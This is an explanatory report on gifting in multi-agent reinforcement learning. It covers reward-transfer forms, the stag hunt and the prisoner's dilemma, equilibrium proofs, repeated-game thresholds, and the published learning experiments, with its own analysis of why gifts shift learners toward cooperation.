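# Gifting in multi-agent reinforcement learning: can self-interested agents learn to share reward?

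## What is gifting, and which problems is it meant to solve?

Gifting is a mechanism in multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. It gives each program the extra option of handing reward to another. Lupu and Precup (2020) introduced the idea in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* to find out whether ordinary learning algorithms, each built to increase only its own reward, would learn to give without being told when. Gifting is meant to help where self-interested learners do badly as a group, such as when they overuse a common resource or settle for a safe but poor arrangement although a better one is available to all of them.

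### Agents, rewards and learning

An agent is a decision-maker that observes its environment and chooses actions. After each action, it receives a reward, a number that the designer has tied to the task (+1 for collecting an apple, for instance). The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action, usually by giving each available action a probability. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) calls one complete run an episode and the sum of an agent's rewards its return. Learning means changing the policy to increase the return.

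The first gifting experiments used a form of Q-learning. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s. After each step, on which it received reward r and arrived in state s′, it corrects the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

The estimate moves a small step, set by the learning rate α, towards the reward just received plus the best return the agent expects from the next state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A deep Q-network does the same but uses a neural network to produce the estimates. To explore, the agent picks a random action with probability ε, which shrinks during training. This matters a good deal for gifting because Lupu and Precup started with ε = 1, so their agents gave gifts at random long before they had any estimate of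 the return from giving.

The simplest way to train several agents is independent learning, in which each agent runs its own copy of the algorithm and treats the others as part of the environment. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, describe this as a kind of bounded rationality, since the agents do not reason about one another's learning. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning*, explain that it also makes the environment unstable, because each agent's experience changes as the others improve.

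An independent learner therefore does not model how a gift today could make the recipient behave better tomorrow. It can only learn this connection from its own later rewards, which requires credit assignment, or working out which earlier action caused a later reward. If the recipient needs thousands of episodes to change its behavior, the benefit arrives long after the gift and is mixed with the effects of everything else that has changed in the meantime.

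The usual formal setting is a Markov game, also called a stochastic game. It has a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule giving the probability of each next state after all agents act, and a separate reward function for each agent. At each step, all agents act at the same time, the game moves to a new state, and each agent receives its own reward. Often an agent sees only part of the state, such as the area in front of it. A game with one state and two players is called a matrix game, and a table of payoffs describes it completely.

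Du and colleagues sort Markov games into three kinds by their rewards: the agents share a single reward, one gains exactly what the other loses, or their interests partly agree and partly conflict. Gifting is meant for the third kind, called mixed-motive games. Agents that share a reward already benefit from each other's success, and in a two-player zero-sum game, no gift can produce a joint gain.

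### Three ways to pay for a gift

Lupu and Precup define a gift as a reward that an agent receives as the direct and immediate effect of another agent's deliberate action. They don't change the environment reward, which comes from the task. They add gifting as one extra action and let the learning algorithm discover how to use it. Gifts are the simplest case of what they call peer rewarding, in which agents influence each other's rewards.

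Somebody has to pay, and the three original forms differ in who does.

| Form | Cost to the giver of a gift worth g | Limit on giving | Effect on total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum | g | None | None |
| Fixed budget | No reward; the budget falls by g | Budget B for each episode | Rises by g |
| Replenishable budget | No reward; the budget falls by g | Budget starts at 0 and grows with the environment reward the agent collects | Rises by g |

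If an agent earns 5 from the task and gives away 2 under zero-sum gifting, it ends with 3, the recipient gains 2, and the total is unchanged. "Zero-sum" describes only the transfer; the game itself need not be zero-sum. Under either budgeted form, the giver keeps its 5, the recipient still gains 2, and the extra 2 comes from outside the task. The agent cannot use its budget for itself, and once a fixed budget runs out, it can give nothing more until the next episode. A replenishable budget grows only with environment reward. Gifts received do not refill it, a restriction Lupu and Precup added to prevent feedback loops in which agents rely on each other's gifts.

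Gifting can add a large amount of outside reward. In Lupu and Precup's test, ten agents gathered apples worth 1 each. With a fixed budget of 40 per agent, gifts of 1 could add up to 400 units of outside reward to an episode. With a replenishable budget, which grew by 1 for every two apples gathered, gifts could add at most 50% of the reward from gathered apples. Lupu and Precup recognized that if the budget were large enough, agents might pursue gifts instead of the task.

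Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, wrote the zero-sum form as a formula. If agent i gives away $g_i$ and each gift is split equally among the other N − 1 agents, agent i's reward changes by

$$\sigma_i = -g_i + \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} g_j$$

Summed over all agents, these changes come to zero.

Giving a gift can also use up an agent's turn, a loss that the reward accounting leaves out. Lupu and Precup's agents gave a gift instead of taking another action, so they lost a step in which they might have gathered an apple, even when a budget covered the gift. Wang and colleagues let agents give a gift alongside an ordinary action, so an agent with two actions now has four, each original action with or without a gift. *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026) keeps the original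 zero-sum and fixed-budget forms but also makes the gift a separate yes-or-no decision, because most of its environments require an ordinary action at every step.

In all of these, the gift is a number that serves as a reward signal. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) objects that work on gifting has covered only such signals, and not the transfer of tangible things that the recipient needs for its task, which most people would call gifts.

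### Why not rewrite the rewards?

A designer who wants cooperation can more directly change the reward each agent receives. Peysakhovich and Lerer, for example, proposed giving every agent the sum of all the agents' rewards. Wang and colleagues object that this requires a central party that can make agents care about each other. With gifting, each agent remains self-interested in the sense that it still learns only from the reward it receives itself. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) makes the same distinction, describing gifting as a redistribution of reward decided by the individual agents rather than by a powerful central controller.

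The contrast is real but smaller than it looks, because a designer has to add the gift action. Wang and colleagues concede that their method works only where this is possible. The designer also sets the gift's size and range and decides where the reward comes from. A fixed budget is an outside subsidy, which Lupu and Precup compare to the incentives a government might offer a company for switching to green technology. The agents still have to learn whether and when to give, and to whom if the rules let them choose.

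### The stag hunt, a problem of trust

Two small games illustrate the problems gifting is meant to solve. In the stag hunt, two agents choose simultaneously whether to hunt a stag or forage for mushrooms. If both hunt, each receives a reward of 2. An agent that forages receives 1 whatever the other does. An agent that hunts alone is injured and receives a negative reward r, which Wang and colleagues set to −6 in their standard case. The first number in each cell is agent 1's reward.

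| | Agent 2 hunts | Agent 2 forages |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 hunts** | 2, 2 | −6, 1 |
| **Agent 1 forages** | 1, −6 | 1, 1 |

Joint hunting and joint foraging are both Nash equilibria, sets of strategies from which no agent gains by changing its own alone. An agent that switches to mushrooms while the other hunts gets 1 instead of 2, and one that hunts while the other forages gets −6 instead of 1. A game with several such equilibria, in which agents do well by matching each other's choice, is a coordination game. Joint hunting is better for both agents and yields the highest sum of environment rewards, which makes it the prosocial outcome.

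It is also a gamble. If the other agent hunts with probability p, hunting pays 2p + r(1 − p) on average, against a certain 1 for foraging. Hunting is at least as good when

$$p \geq \frac{1-r}{2-r}$$

With r = −6 that comes to 7/8. An agent that is 80 per cent sure of its partner should stay with the mushrooms.

Game theorists express the same thing by saying that joint foraging is the risk-dominant equilibrium, the safer one for an agent unsure of the others. To compare two equilibria, they multiply together what each player would lose by deviating from it alone; the equilibrium with the larger product risk-dominates. At joint hunting each player would lose 1, so the product is 1. At joint foraging each would lose 1 − r, which is 7 in the standard case, and the product is 49. Wang and colleagues vary r to make the game more or less dangerous:

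| Reward for hunting alone (r) | Probability needed before hunting pays | Average from hunting if the partner tosses a coin | Product of losses at joint foraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (low risk) | 3/4 | 0 | 9 |
| −6 (medium risk) | 7/8 | −2 | 49 |
| −10 (high risk) | 11/12 | −4 | 121 |

The coin-toss column explains why learners so often end up foraging. Early in training, policies are close to random. An agent that tries hunting finds a partner about half the time, averages −2 in the standard game, and soon rates hunting below foraging. It hunts less. Its partner now finds hunting worse still, and hunts less too. Albrecht and colleagues describe this feedback loop for a milder stag hunt, in which a lone hunter merely gets nothing. The set of starting points from which learning ends at a given equilibrium is that equilibrium's basin of attraction, and the basin of joint foraging is the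 larger one here. (There is a third equilibrium, in which both agents hunt with probability exactly 7/8, but it is unstable, and Wang and colleagues say that learners do not settle there in practice.)

In this game, an agent that is certain its partner will hunt does best by hunting too, so it has no incentive to defect. The only obstacle to cooperation is uncertainty about whether the partner will hunt.

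### The prisoner's dilemma, a problem of temptation

In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent can cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives a reward of -1. If both defect, each receives -2. If only one defects, it receives 0 and the other receives -3.

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

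If agent 2 cooperates, agent 1 gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. If agent 2 defects, agent 1 gets −2 by defecting and −3 by cooperating. Defecting is better by 1 in both cases, so *Inducing Cooperative behaviour in Sequential-Social dilemmas through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls it the rational choice regardless of what the other agent does. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the single game, and its total payoff of −4 is the worst in the table. The stag hunt's 7/8 threshold has no counterpart here, because an agent gains by defecting even when it is certain that its partner will cooperate.

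Leibo and colleagues distinguish the two motives, greed and fear, by comparing four payoffs. R is the reward for mutual cooperation, P is the punishment for mutual defection, T is the temptation payoff for a lone defector, and S is the sucker's payoff for the defector's victim. Greed is present when T > R, and fear is present when P > S. *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019) measures greed as T − R and fear as P − S. Both equal 1 in this prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt with r = −6, greed is absent because T − R = 1 − 2 = −1, while fear is 1 − (−6) = 7.

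Leibo and colleagues count a game as a social dilemma if R exceeds both P and S, 2R exceeds T + S, and either greed or fear is present. The stag hunt qualifies because it involves fear, though not greed. A stricter definition requires that each agent gain by defecting even though all do better if all cooperate. The prisoner's dilemma meets this definition, but the stag hunt does not. The stricter definition is more useful for studying gifting, because a remedy for fear may not work against greed.

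In a richer Markov game, no single action amounts to cooperating. Leibo and colleagues built Gathering, a game in which two players collect apples and can fire a beam at each other; two hits take a player out of the game for a while. Firing earns nothing by itself, but it leaves more apples for the shooter. Agents trained where apples were scarce, or where a hit removed the rival for longer, fired often. The researchers then took policies from the peaceful settings as cooperators and policies from the aggressive ones as defectors, matched them against each other, and entered the resulting rewards in a two-by-two table, which had the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. Gathering can therefore pose the same problem as the table above, although cooperation in it is a matter of degree and belongs to whole policies.

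Learners do not always reach an equilibrium. Albrecht and colleagues cite an analysis by Wunder, Littman and Babes in which idealised independent Q-learners in games like the prisoner's dilemma can fluctuate chaotically and average a higher reward than they would get from mutual defection. Repeating the game also changes which equilibria are possible. If two agents meet repeatedly and remember the last round, one can cooperate for as long as the other does and defect in response to defection. Sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation this way without gifts, so gifting in a repeated game has to be compared with plain reciprocity. Repetition also creates new uses for gifts because, as Wang and colleagues note, an agent's policy can then depend on having received one.

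### What a gift can change

An unconditional gift does not make hunting any safer relative to foraging, because the recipient gets the gift either way. Suppose that agent 1 gives agent 2 a gift of 10 in the standard stag hunt. If agent 2 hunts alone, it ends with 4 instead of −6, but if it forages, it ends with 11 instead of 1. Hunting alone is still worse by 7. Likewise, in the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is still better by 1 after an unconditional gift of any size.

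Within a single round, a gift can change the recipient's best choice only if the gift depends on that choice. Any other effect has to come through learning. Wang and colleagues describe gifts as lowering the recipient's risk and encouraging it to take the riskier action, but their gifts are unconditional, so this effect needs explaining. It is even harder to explain why an agent would give, because in a single round a zero-sum gift is a loss to the giver.

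### Three meanings of "learning to share"

The claim that agents have learned to share reward can mean three things. The first is that they keep giving, and the evidence is how often they give late in training, after random exploration has faded. The second is that they cooperate because giving was possible, even if they stopped giving long ago. The evidence for this is a comparison with otherwise identical agents that never had a gift action. The third is only that total reward goes up.

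Gifting can help agents even if they rarely give by the end of training, so the final gift rate is not enough to judge whether gifting works. Lupu and Precup's agents almost stopped giving, yet of the groups tested, only those with zero-sum gifts avoided a collapse of the shared resource.

Total reward can also mislead by rising without mutual cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, it rises from −4 to −3 if one of two defectors starts cooperating and the other exploits it. In the stag hunt, two foragers with gift budgets can raise their received reward by giving to each other while each still earns 1 from the task. Lupu and Precup's measure of average return includes both gifts and environment reward, so under a budget, part of any increase may come from the gifts. The sum of environment rewards is a safer measure. Under zero-sum gifting, the totals with and without gifts are equal because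 the giver loses what the recipient gains, so either total can rise only if the agents change what they do.

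## Why would a self-interested agent give reward away?

In a game that agents play only once, a self-interested agent has no reason to give a zero-sum gift. Wang and colleagues prove this for any number of agents. They also prove that adding the gift option does not change the game's pure equilibria, in which each agent plays one action for certain.

### Why a single round leaves no room for gifts

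Take any agent and hold fixed what all the others do, including their gifts. The agent has picked an ordinary action and is considering whether to add a gift of g. Its environment reward depends only on the ordinary actions, so the gift does not change it. The gifts it receives do not depend on its own gift either. The only thing that changes is the cost:

$$\text{payoff with the gift} - \text{payoff without it} = -g$$

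Whatever the other agents do, an agent gets more reward from an action without a gift than from the same action with one. Game theorists say that the action without the gift strictly dominates the action with it.

Therefore, no equilibrium contains a gift, because an agent that gives can always gain by dropping the gift. Every pure equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium of the extended game when no agent gives. An agent gains nothing by changing its ordinary action, since the agents were already at an equilibrium, and adding a gift, with or without that change, only lowers its reward. Conversely, if no agent can gain by deviating in the extended game, none can gain in the original, which offers fewer ways to deviate. The argument also covers mixed equilibria, in which agents randomize, because no agent in equilibrium puts any probability on a strictly dominated action.

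The table illustrates this with the stag hunt. It gives agent 1's reward after gifts in the standard game, where an agent that hunts alone loses 6 and a gift is worth 10.

| Agent 1's choice | Agent 2 hunts | Agent 2 forages | Agent 2 hunts and gives | Agent 2 forages and gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt | 2 | −6 | 12 | 4 |
| Forage | 1 | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| Hunt and give | −8 | −16 | 2 | −6 |
| Forage and give | −9 | −9 | 1 | 1 |

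The giver's payoffs in each row with a gift are exactly 10 lower than in the row with the same ordinary action and no gift. Wang and colleagues welcome this result because it means any benefit in their stag hunt experiments must come from the path the agents take during training, not from a new equilibrium.

The proof relies on each gift reducing the giver's own reward. When gifts come from a fixed budget instead, an agent in a single round earns exactly as much by giving as by not giving, provided that the gift does not use up its turn. Gifts can then appear in an equilibrium, but only because the agent is indifferent. Lupu and Precup saw giving fade under both budgeted and zero-sum gifting, and they offer the similar explanation that each agent does best by accepting the others' gifts and spending its own time gathering apples.

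### Conditional and unconditional gifts

A gift might still be worth its cost if it bought better behavior from the recipient. An unconditional gift cannot do this in a single round, and what the stag hunt showed earlier holds in any game. If the recipient earns u(a) from action a and u(b) from action b, the difference between them after a gift of g is

$$[u(a)+g]-[u(b)+g]=u(a)-u(b)$$

The size of the gift does not matter. Nor does it matter whether the giver gives at random, as long as the chance of a gift does not depend on what the recipient does.

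With a conditional gift, the giver transfers an amount of reward g only if the recipient takes a certain action. Switching to that action becomes the recipient's best choice once g exceeds the reward it loses by switching. The giver will give no more than it gains from the switch. If the giver's gain is larger than the recipient's loss, any gift between those two amounts leaves both better off.

Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026) illustrate this in *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* with a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual defection gives each agent 0.2, while a lone defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. If one agent switches from mutual defection to cooperation, it loses 0.2 and the other gains 0.8, so both are better off if the defector transfers between 0.2 and 0.8 to the cooperator. Liu and colleagues describe such transfers as a commitment device rather than charity.

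A gift can depend on what the recipient does only if the giver sees that action before giving or commits to a rule beforehand. In Wang and colleagues' games, agents choose gifts and ordinary actions simultaneously, so no gift can depend on what the recipient does in the same round.

### Buying cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma

The same analysis applies to the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section. From here on, figures without a cited source are this report's own calculations from the payoffs of the two example games.

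Suppose that agent A will give agent B 1.1 if B cooperates. If A keeps its word, the payoffs become:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | −2.1, 0.1 | −3, 0 |
| **A defects** | −1.1, −1.9 | −2, −2 |

B now does better by cooperating, whatever A does. If A cooperates, B gets 0.1 instead of 0, and if A defects, B gets −1.9 instead of −2. A still does better by defecting, so A defects and B cooperates, which gives A −1.1 and B −1.9. Both do better than the −2 they would get from mutual defection.

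Any gift between 1 and 2 would work, because B needs more than 1 to make up for being the victim and A gains 2 when B switches. In the notation of the previous section, B needs more than P − S and A gains T − P, so a deal is possible when T + S > 2P, that is, when one defector and one victim together earn more than two defectors. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024) derives the same condition for symmetric prisoner's dilemmas. The paper sets the payoff for mutual defection at 1 and the victim's payoff at 0, and finds that paying is profitable if a lone defector earns more than 2. Adding 3 to every payoff in our example puts it in this form, with a lone defector earning 3.

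A still exploits B and only compensates B for it, so this is not mutual cooperation, and the sum of environment rewards is −3, below the prosocial −2. The gain can also be split very unevenly. In Kolumbus and colleagues' example, two defectors earn 1/3 each, and a payment slightly above 1/3 raises the payer's reward to almost 5/3 but leaves the recipient barely better off than before.

All of this assumes that A gives the gift. Once B has cooperated, A has an environment reward of 0, and giving would lower it to −1.1. The gift can no longer affect B's choice, so A keeps the reward. If B foresees this, it expects −3 from cooperating and −2 from defecting, so it defects. The arrangement therefore fails in a single round without enforcement.

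### How repetition can rescue the arrangement

Now the same two agents play repeatedly, with no known last round. In each round B cooperates, and A defects and then pays B 1.1. If either agent fails to do its part, both defect and give nothing in every later round. This threat is credible because mutual defection is an equilibrium of the single-round game.

Let δ be A's discount factor from one round to the next. If A keeps paying, it gets −1.1 in every round. If it stops, it gets 0 once and −2 in each round after that. Paying is at least as good when

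$$\frac{-1.1}{1-\delta} \geq 0+\frac{-2\delta}{1-\delta}$$

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives −1.1 ≥ −2δ, or δ ≥ 0.55. If A stops giving, it saves 1.1 once but loses 0.9 in every later round, so it has to value later rounds enough to keep giving. For a gift of g, the threshold for δ is g/2.

As long as A gives it reward, B gets −1.9 by cooperating and −2 by defecting, both now and later, so B cooperates however little it values the future.

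The order of moves makes a large difference to B. If A gives at the same moment as B acts, as in Wang and colleagues' games, B can take the gift and defect, getting −2 + 1.1 = −0.9 once and −2 from then on. B needs a discount factor of at least 10/11, or about 0.91, to prefer the steady −1.9. A larger gift makes B more willing to continue and A less willing. For a gift of size g, the minimum discount factor is 1/g for B and g/2 for A. These are equal when the gift is about 1.41, and both agents then need a discount factor of about 0.71.

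The arrangement would break down if both agents knew which round was last. A would not give in that round, so B would not cooperate in it. Neither would then have anything to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The threat also works only if B knows who failed to give, which is harder to tell in a large group.

Reciprocity without gifts requires less patience. If both agents cooperate until one defects, each gets −1 per round, and neither gains by defecting if its discount factor is at least 0.5. Both agents also do better than they would if one gave the other reward for cooperating alone. Reciprocity is therefore the better option when, as here, the agents are equally patient and face the same payoffs.

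Gifts are more useful when the agents differ in patience. Suppose one agent has a discount factor of 0.45 and its partner 0.9. Without gifts, the impatient agent defects, because its discounted total is −1.82 if it keeps cooperating and −1.64 if it defects now and faces mutual defection afterwards. If its partner gives it 0.2 after each round in which it cooperates, its total from cooperating rises to −1.45, and cooperation becomes the better choice. The patient partner is willing to give because its total is −12 if it keeps cooperating and giving, compared with −18 if it defects.

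The payments can also go in the opposite direction. In *The optimal degree of cooperation in the repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Fong and Surti (2009) analysed the infinitely repeated game with side payments for every combination of discount factors. They looked for the best equilibria, in which neither player could do better without the other doing worse. They found that when both players are patient enough, these equilibria involve full cooperation, supported by repeated payments from the less patient player to the more patient one. But when the players' patience differs widely, full cooperation does not always give the best equilibrium payoffs, even where it yields the highest total in each round.

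The 0.55 threshold shows when the paid arrangement can be an equilibrium, but agents may not reach it. In *Prisoners' Other Dilemma*, Blonski and Spagnolo note that standard models of repeated cooperation ignore how much a player loses when its partner cheats. When they include this loss, they find that for a significant range of payoffs and discount factors, every cooperative equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma is risk-dominated.

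The same worry applies to B, which risks 1 in the first round to gain 0.1 per round. Suppose B believes that A will always pay with probability q and will otherwise never pay, in which case B defects after the first round. Cooperating is worthwhile for B if

$$\frac{0.1\,q}{1-\delta} \geq 1-q$$

B must be about 82% sure of A when δ = 0.55, but only 50% sure when δ = 0.9. Early in training, an agent whose partner still acts at random has little reason to be 82% sure.

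### Three routes by which giving could pay

Giving reward away could benefit the giver if the agents interact repeatedly, if they can make binding promises, or if the gift influences how the recipient learns. Repeated interaction helps only if the agents meet several times within an episode and can respond to what happened before, so training over thousands of episodes is not enough by itself. In Wang and colleagues' one-shot games, each episode is a single round and every agent receives the same constant observation, so a policy cannot react to an earlier gift.

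A binding promise removes A's option to keep the money after B has cooperated. Liu and colleagues compare it to placing the payment in escrow and releasing it only if the recipient complies. In a coordination game, such a promise can even be free. Suppose A promises B 8 in the standard stag hunt if B hunts while A forages. Hunting alone now gives B 2 instead of −6, so B hunts whatever A does. A then earns 2 by hunting and −7 by foraging, so A hunts too and never has to pay.

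*K-Implementation* (2011) develops this idea for an outside party that can promise payments but cannot change the rules of the game, and stresses that some offers never have to be paid if the players behave as desired. Kolumbus and colleagues show that one of the players can do the same with learning agents. If the outcome with the highest total reward is already an equilibrium, any player can steer the agents to it with an average payment per round that shrinks towards zero, but in the prisoner's dilemma A has to pay 1.1 in every round. In experiments with people, Charness, Fréchette and Qin (2005) found that binding offers made cooperation in such games much more common. However, *Two-player preplay negotiation games with conditional offers* (2013) cites a proof by Jackson and Wilkie that in some games side payments cannot support an efficient outcome.

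The remaining reason to give reward now is to change what the recipient learns. Kolumbus and colleagues study agents that, over a long run, do at least about as well as the best single action would have done in hindsight. Such an agent can respond to payments without understanding a deal. If cooperation reliably earns it 0.1 more than defection, the share of rounds in which it defects shrinks toward zero. Kolumbus and colleagues prove that in two-player games, no equilibrium with payments leaves either player worse off than having no payments, and that in many games at least one player gains by starting to pay.

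In Kolumbus and colleagues' model, however, the agents' users choose the payment rules and keep them fixed while the agents learn. They do not study how users would arrive at those rules, so their results show that there is an incentive to pay, but not that a learning agent would discover it.

An agent that decides each time whether to give also has an incentive to cheat a partner that learns slowly. Suppose that A stops giving and B cooperates for n more rounds before it returns to defection. A then prefers to keep giving only if δⁿ ≥ 0.55, which requires a discount factor of at least about 0.94 if B takes 10 rounds to react and 0.994 if it takes 100. If B's behavior changes only in later episodes, the effect isn't part of the return that A is learning to increase, so A ignores it. To give for this reason, A would need to take B's future learning into account, an approach called opponent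 shaping.

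## How can gifts that die out still lead agents to cooperate?

Gifts can influence where learning ends even if every agent has stopped giving by then. The stag hunt has two stable equilibria, joint hunting and joint foraging, and the path that the agents' policies take during training decides which one they reach. If giving shifts that path early on, the agents can settle on hunting and keep hunting after the gifts stop. Wang and colleagues looked for this effect by calculating the paths of idealized learners exactly and by training deep Q-networks on the same game. Gifts made joint hunting more likely in both cases, at least where hunting alone was dangerous. They explain that a gift lowers the recipient's risk, but that part of their account fails because the recipient in their one-shot game gets the gift whatever it does.

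### Calculating the path of learning

In the calculation, each agent chooses among four actions: hunt, forage, hunt and give, or forage and give. It keeps one number x for each action, called a logit, and a softmax function turns the four logits into probabilities:

$$\pi(a)=\frac{e^{x_a}}{\sum_b e^{x_b}}$$

The agent's action probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If one action's logit is 3 higher than another's, the agent takes that action about 20 times as often.

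A policy-gradient learner moves its logits in the direction that raises its expected reward. It normally has to estimate that direction from samples, but a one-shot game with known payoffs is simple enough to calculate it exactly, and Wang and colleagues did so. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, write the resulting change in each logit as

$$\Delta x_a \propto \pi(a)\,[\,u(a)-\bar u\,]$$

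Here u(a) is the average reward from action a against the partner's current policy, and ū is the average reward across all the agent's actions, weighted by how often it currently takes each one. An action that earns more than ū becomes more likely, and its probability rises more if the agent already takes it often. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives the same formula for symmetric games. The factor π(a) matters more here than the gifts do.

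The two agents have four logits each, and these eight numbers change by a fixed rule, so each starting point leads to one outcome. Wang and colleagues ran the system from a grid of starting points and recorded which ones ended in the joint-hunting equilibrium, mapping its basin of attraction. They began with a gift of 10 and the standard game, in which a lone hunter gets r = −6. The logits of the two giving actions started between 3 below and 3 above the logit of plain foraging, so an agent initially took each giving action from about 20 times less often to about 20 times more often than it plainly foraged.

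Without gifts, a sharp line divides the starting points that lead to hunting from those that lead to foraging. Adding gifts led some starting points on the foraging side to hunting instead. Wang and colleagues repeated the calculation for every whole-number gift from 1 to 20 and for r = −2, −6 and −10. In every case, gifting increased the share of starting points that led to hunting, and larger gifts increased it more. However, the size of the increase depends on the starting points they chose. Agents give often in many of these, and an agent that almost never gives at the start is practically playing the original game.

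In an appendix, Wang and colleagues follow agents that give often at first. These agents give less and less as they learn, and their final policies contain no gifts, as the dominance argument in the previous section implies.

Without gifts, the agents are unlikely to learn to hunt together. At least one must start above the 7/8 threshold, or both will drift toward foraging. If all starting probabilities are equally likely, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (7/8)², or about 23%, and even then hunting is not certain. A theorem in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (2021) gives this figure as an upper limit on how often policy gradients find the hunt in the standard game. The limit is 44% for r = −2 and 16% for r = −10. The same paper includes runs with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, on a stag hunt with somewhat different payoffs.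 The agents rarely ended up hunting, and they did so less often as the lone hunter's reward fell.

### What happened with deep Q-networks

The exact calculation assumes that the agents know their average payoffs, so Wang and colleagues ran a more realistic test with deep Q-networks, which learn from the rewards they happen to receive. Each agent had its own network, the gift was again 10, and the probability ε of a random action fell from 0.3 to 0.01 over 20,000 steps. For each game, they compared 1,024 runs from random starts with and without gifting.

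The experiments also included several variants of the two-player stag hunt. In the games with three and four players, each agent picks one action, plays it against all the others, and receives its average reward from those pairings. In the repeated game, two agents play ten rounds, and each sees the other's latest action. Assurance is a milder coordination game in which both agents get 2 if they match on the better action, 1 if they match on the worse one, and 0 if they don't match.

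The table gives the share of runs that ended in the prosocial equilibrium. The intervals are this report's own estimates of sampling error and assume that all runs are independent.

| Game | Without gifting | With gifting | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, high risk (r = −10) | 0.0% | 19.0% | +19.0 (16.6 to 21.4) |
| Stag hunt, medium risk (r = −6) | 8.6% | 21.4% | +12.8 (9.8 to 15.8) |
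| Stag hunt, low risk (r = −2) | 25.4% | 22.0% | −3.4 (−7.1 to 0.3) |
| Three players, medium risk | 7.8% | 12.1% | +4.3 (1.7 to 6.9) |
| Four players, medium risk | 5.1% | 7.4% | +2.3 (0.2 to 4.4) |
| Repeated stag hunt, medium risk | 0.0% | 19.7% | +19.7 (17.3 to 22.1) |
| Assurance | 56.8% | 63.3% | +6.5 (2.3 to 10.7) |

Chance cannot plausibly explain the gains in the high-risk, medium-risk and repeated games. The gains with three players and in Assurance are smaller but still fairly clear. The four-player gain is marginal, because its interval barely excludes zero and one result that strong could easily occur by chance among seven comparisons. The low-risk loss might not be real. Wang and colleagues treat it as a slight harm and suggest that two extra actions make exploration harder, which leaves each agent less sure of its partner and so favors foraging.

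They conclude that repeating the game makes coordination harder both with and without gifts. The fall without gifts, from 8.6% to 0.0%, is clear, but the fall with gifts, from 21.4% to 19.7%, is well within sampling error. They call the repeated runs preliminary. The proof that gifts must vanish does not cover these runs, because an agent can respond in one round to what its partner did in the previous one.

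With gifting, hunting succeeds in 22.0%, 21.4% and 19.0% of runs as the risk rises, rates too close to tell apart. Without gifts, the rate falls from a quarter of runs to none. Gifts therefore seem to remove most of the effect of risk, but success never rises much above one run in five.

Wang and colleagues also varied the gift size in the Q-network runs. The riskier the game, the larger the gift had to be to help.

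### Do gifts make hunting less risky?

An unconditional gift does not change the difference between the recipient's rewards for hunting and foraging, so it cannot reduce the risk that Wang and colleagues point to. Something else must have moved the agents toward hunting in the exact calculation.

We can find it by examining a single learning step. This analysis is the report's own and holds only for softmax policies that follow exact gradients. Suppose that in the standard game, with a gift of 10, both agents hunt with probability 0.6, forage with probability 0.2, and take each of the giving actions with probability 0.1. Each agent's partner then hunts 70% of the time and gives 20% of the time. On average, hunting earns −0.4 from the environment, foraging earns 1, and the partner's gifts add 2 to the reward for every action.

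| Action | Probability | Average reward | Compared with the agent's overall average of 0.02 | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt | 0.6 | 1.6 | +1.58 | +0.948 |
| Forage | 0.2 | 3.0 | +2.98 | +0.596 |
| Hunt and give | 0.1 | −8.4 | −8.42 | −0.842 |
| Forage and give | 0.1 | −7.0 | −7.02 | −0.702 |

Foraging still pays 1.4 more than hunting, yet the logit for hunting rises by 0.352 relative to the logit for foraging. For two agents that also hunt 70% of the time but never give, the logit for hunting falls by 0.588 relative to the logit for foraging, so they learn to hunt less.

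The agent shifts toward hunting because its own gifts lower its average reward to 0.02, which is less than either action earns without a gift. The gradient therefore favors both plain actions. Because it multiplies each action's advantage by the action's probability, most of the credit goes to the plain action the agent already takes more often, which here is hunting.

The two forces separate neatly in a formula. Let h and f be the average environment rewards from hunting and foraging, p and q the probabilities of plain hunting and plain foraging, and P the agent's total probability of hunting, with or without a gift. If it gives with total probability G and each gift costs g, then the logit for hunting gains on the logit for foraging at the rate

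$$(h-f)\,[\,p(1-P)+qP\,]\;+\;g\,G\,(p-q)$$

The first term compares what the two actions earn from the environment. In the example it is −0.448 and favors foraging. The second term, which comes from the agent's own gifts, is +0.8 and favors whichever plain action is more common.

Gifts received appear nowhere in the formula. If the partner stopped giving but hunted just as often, the agent's gain toward hunting would still be 0.352. An agent that received gifts but never gave any would get −0.588, the same as in a game with no gifts at all. The push therefore acts on the giver, which is the opposite of what the risk explanation implies. (The recipient's risk does fall a little in the end, but only because a partner that hunts more is a safer partner.)

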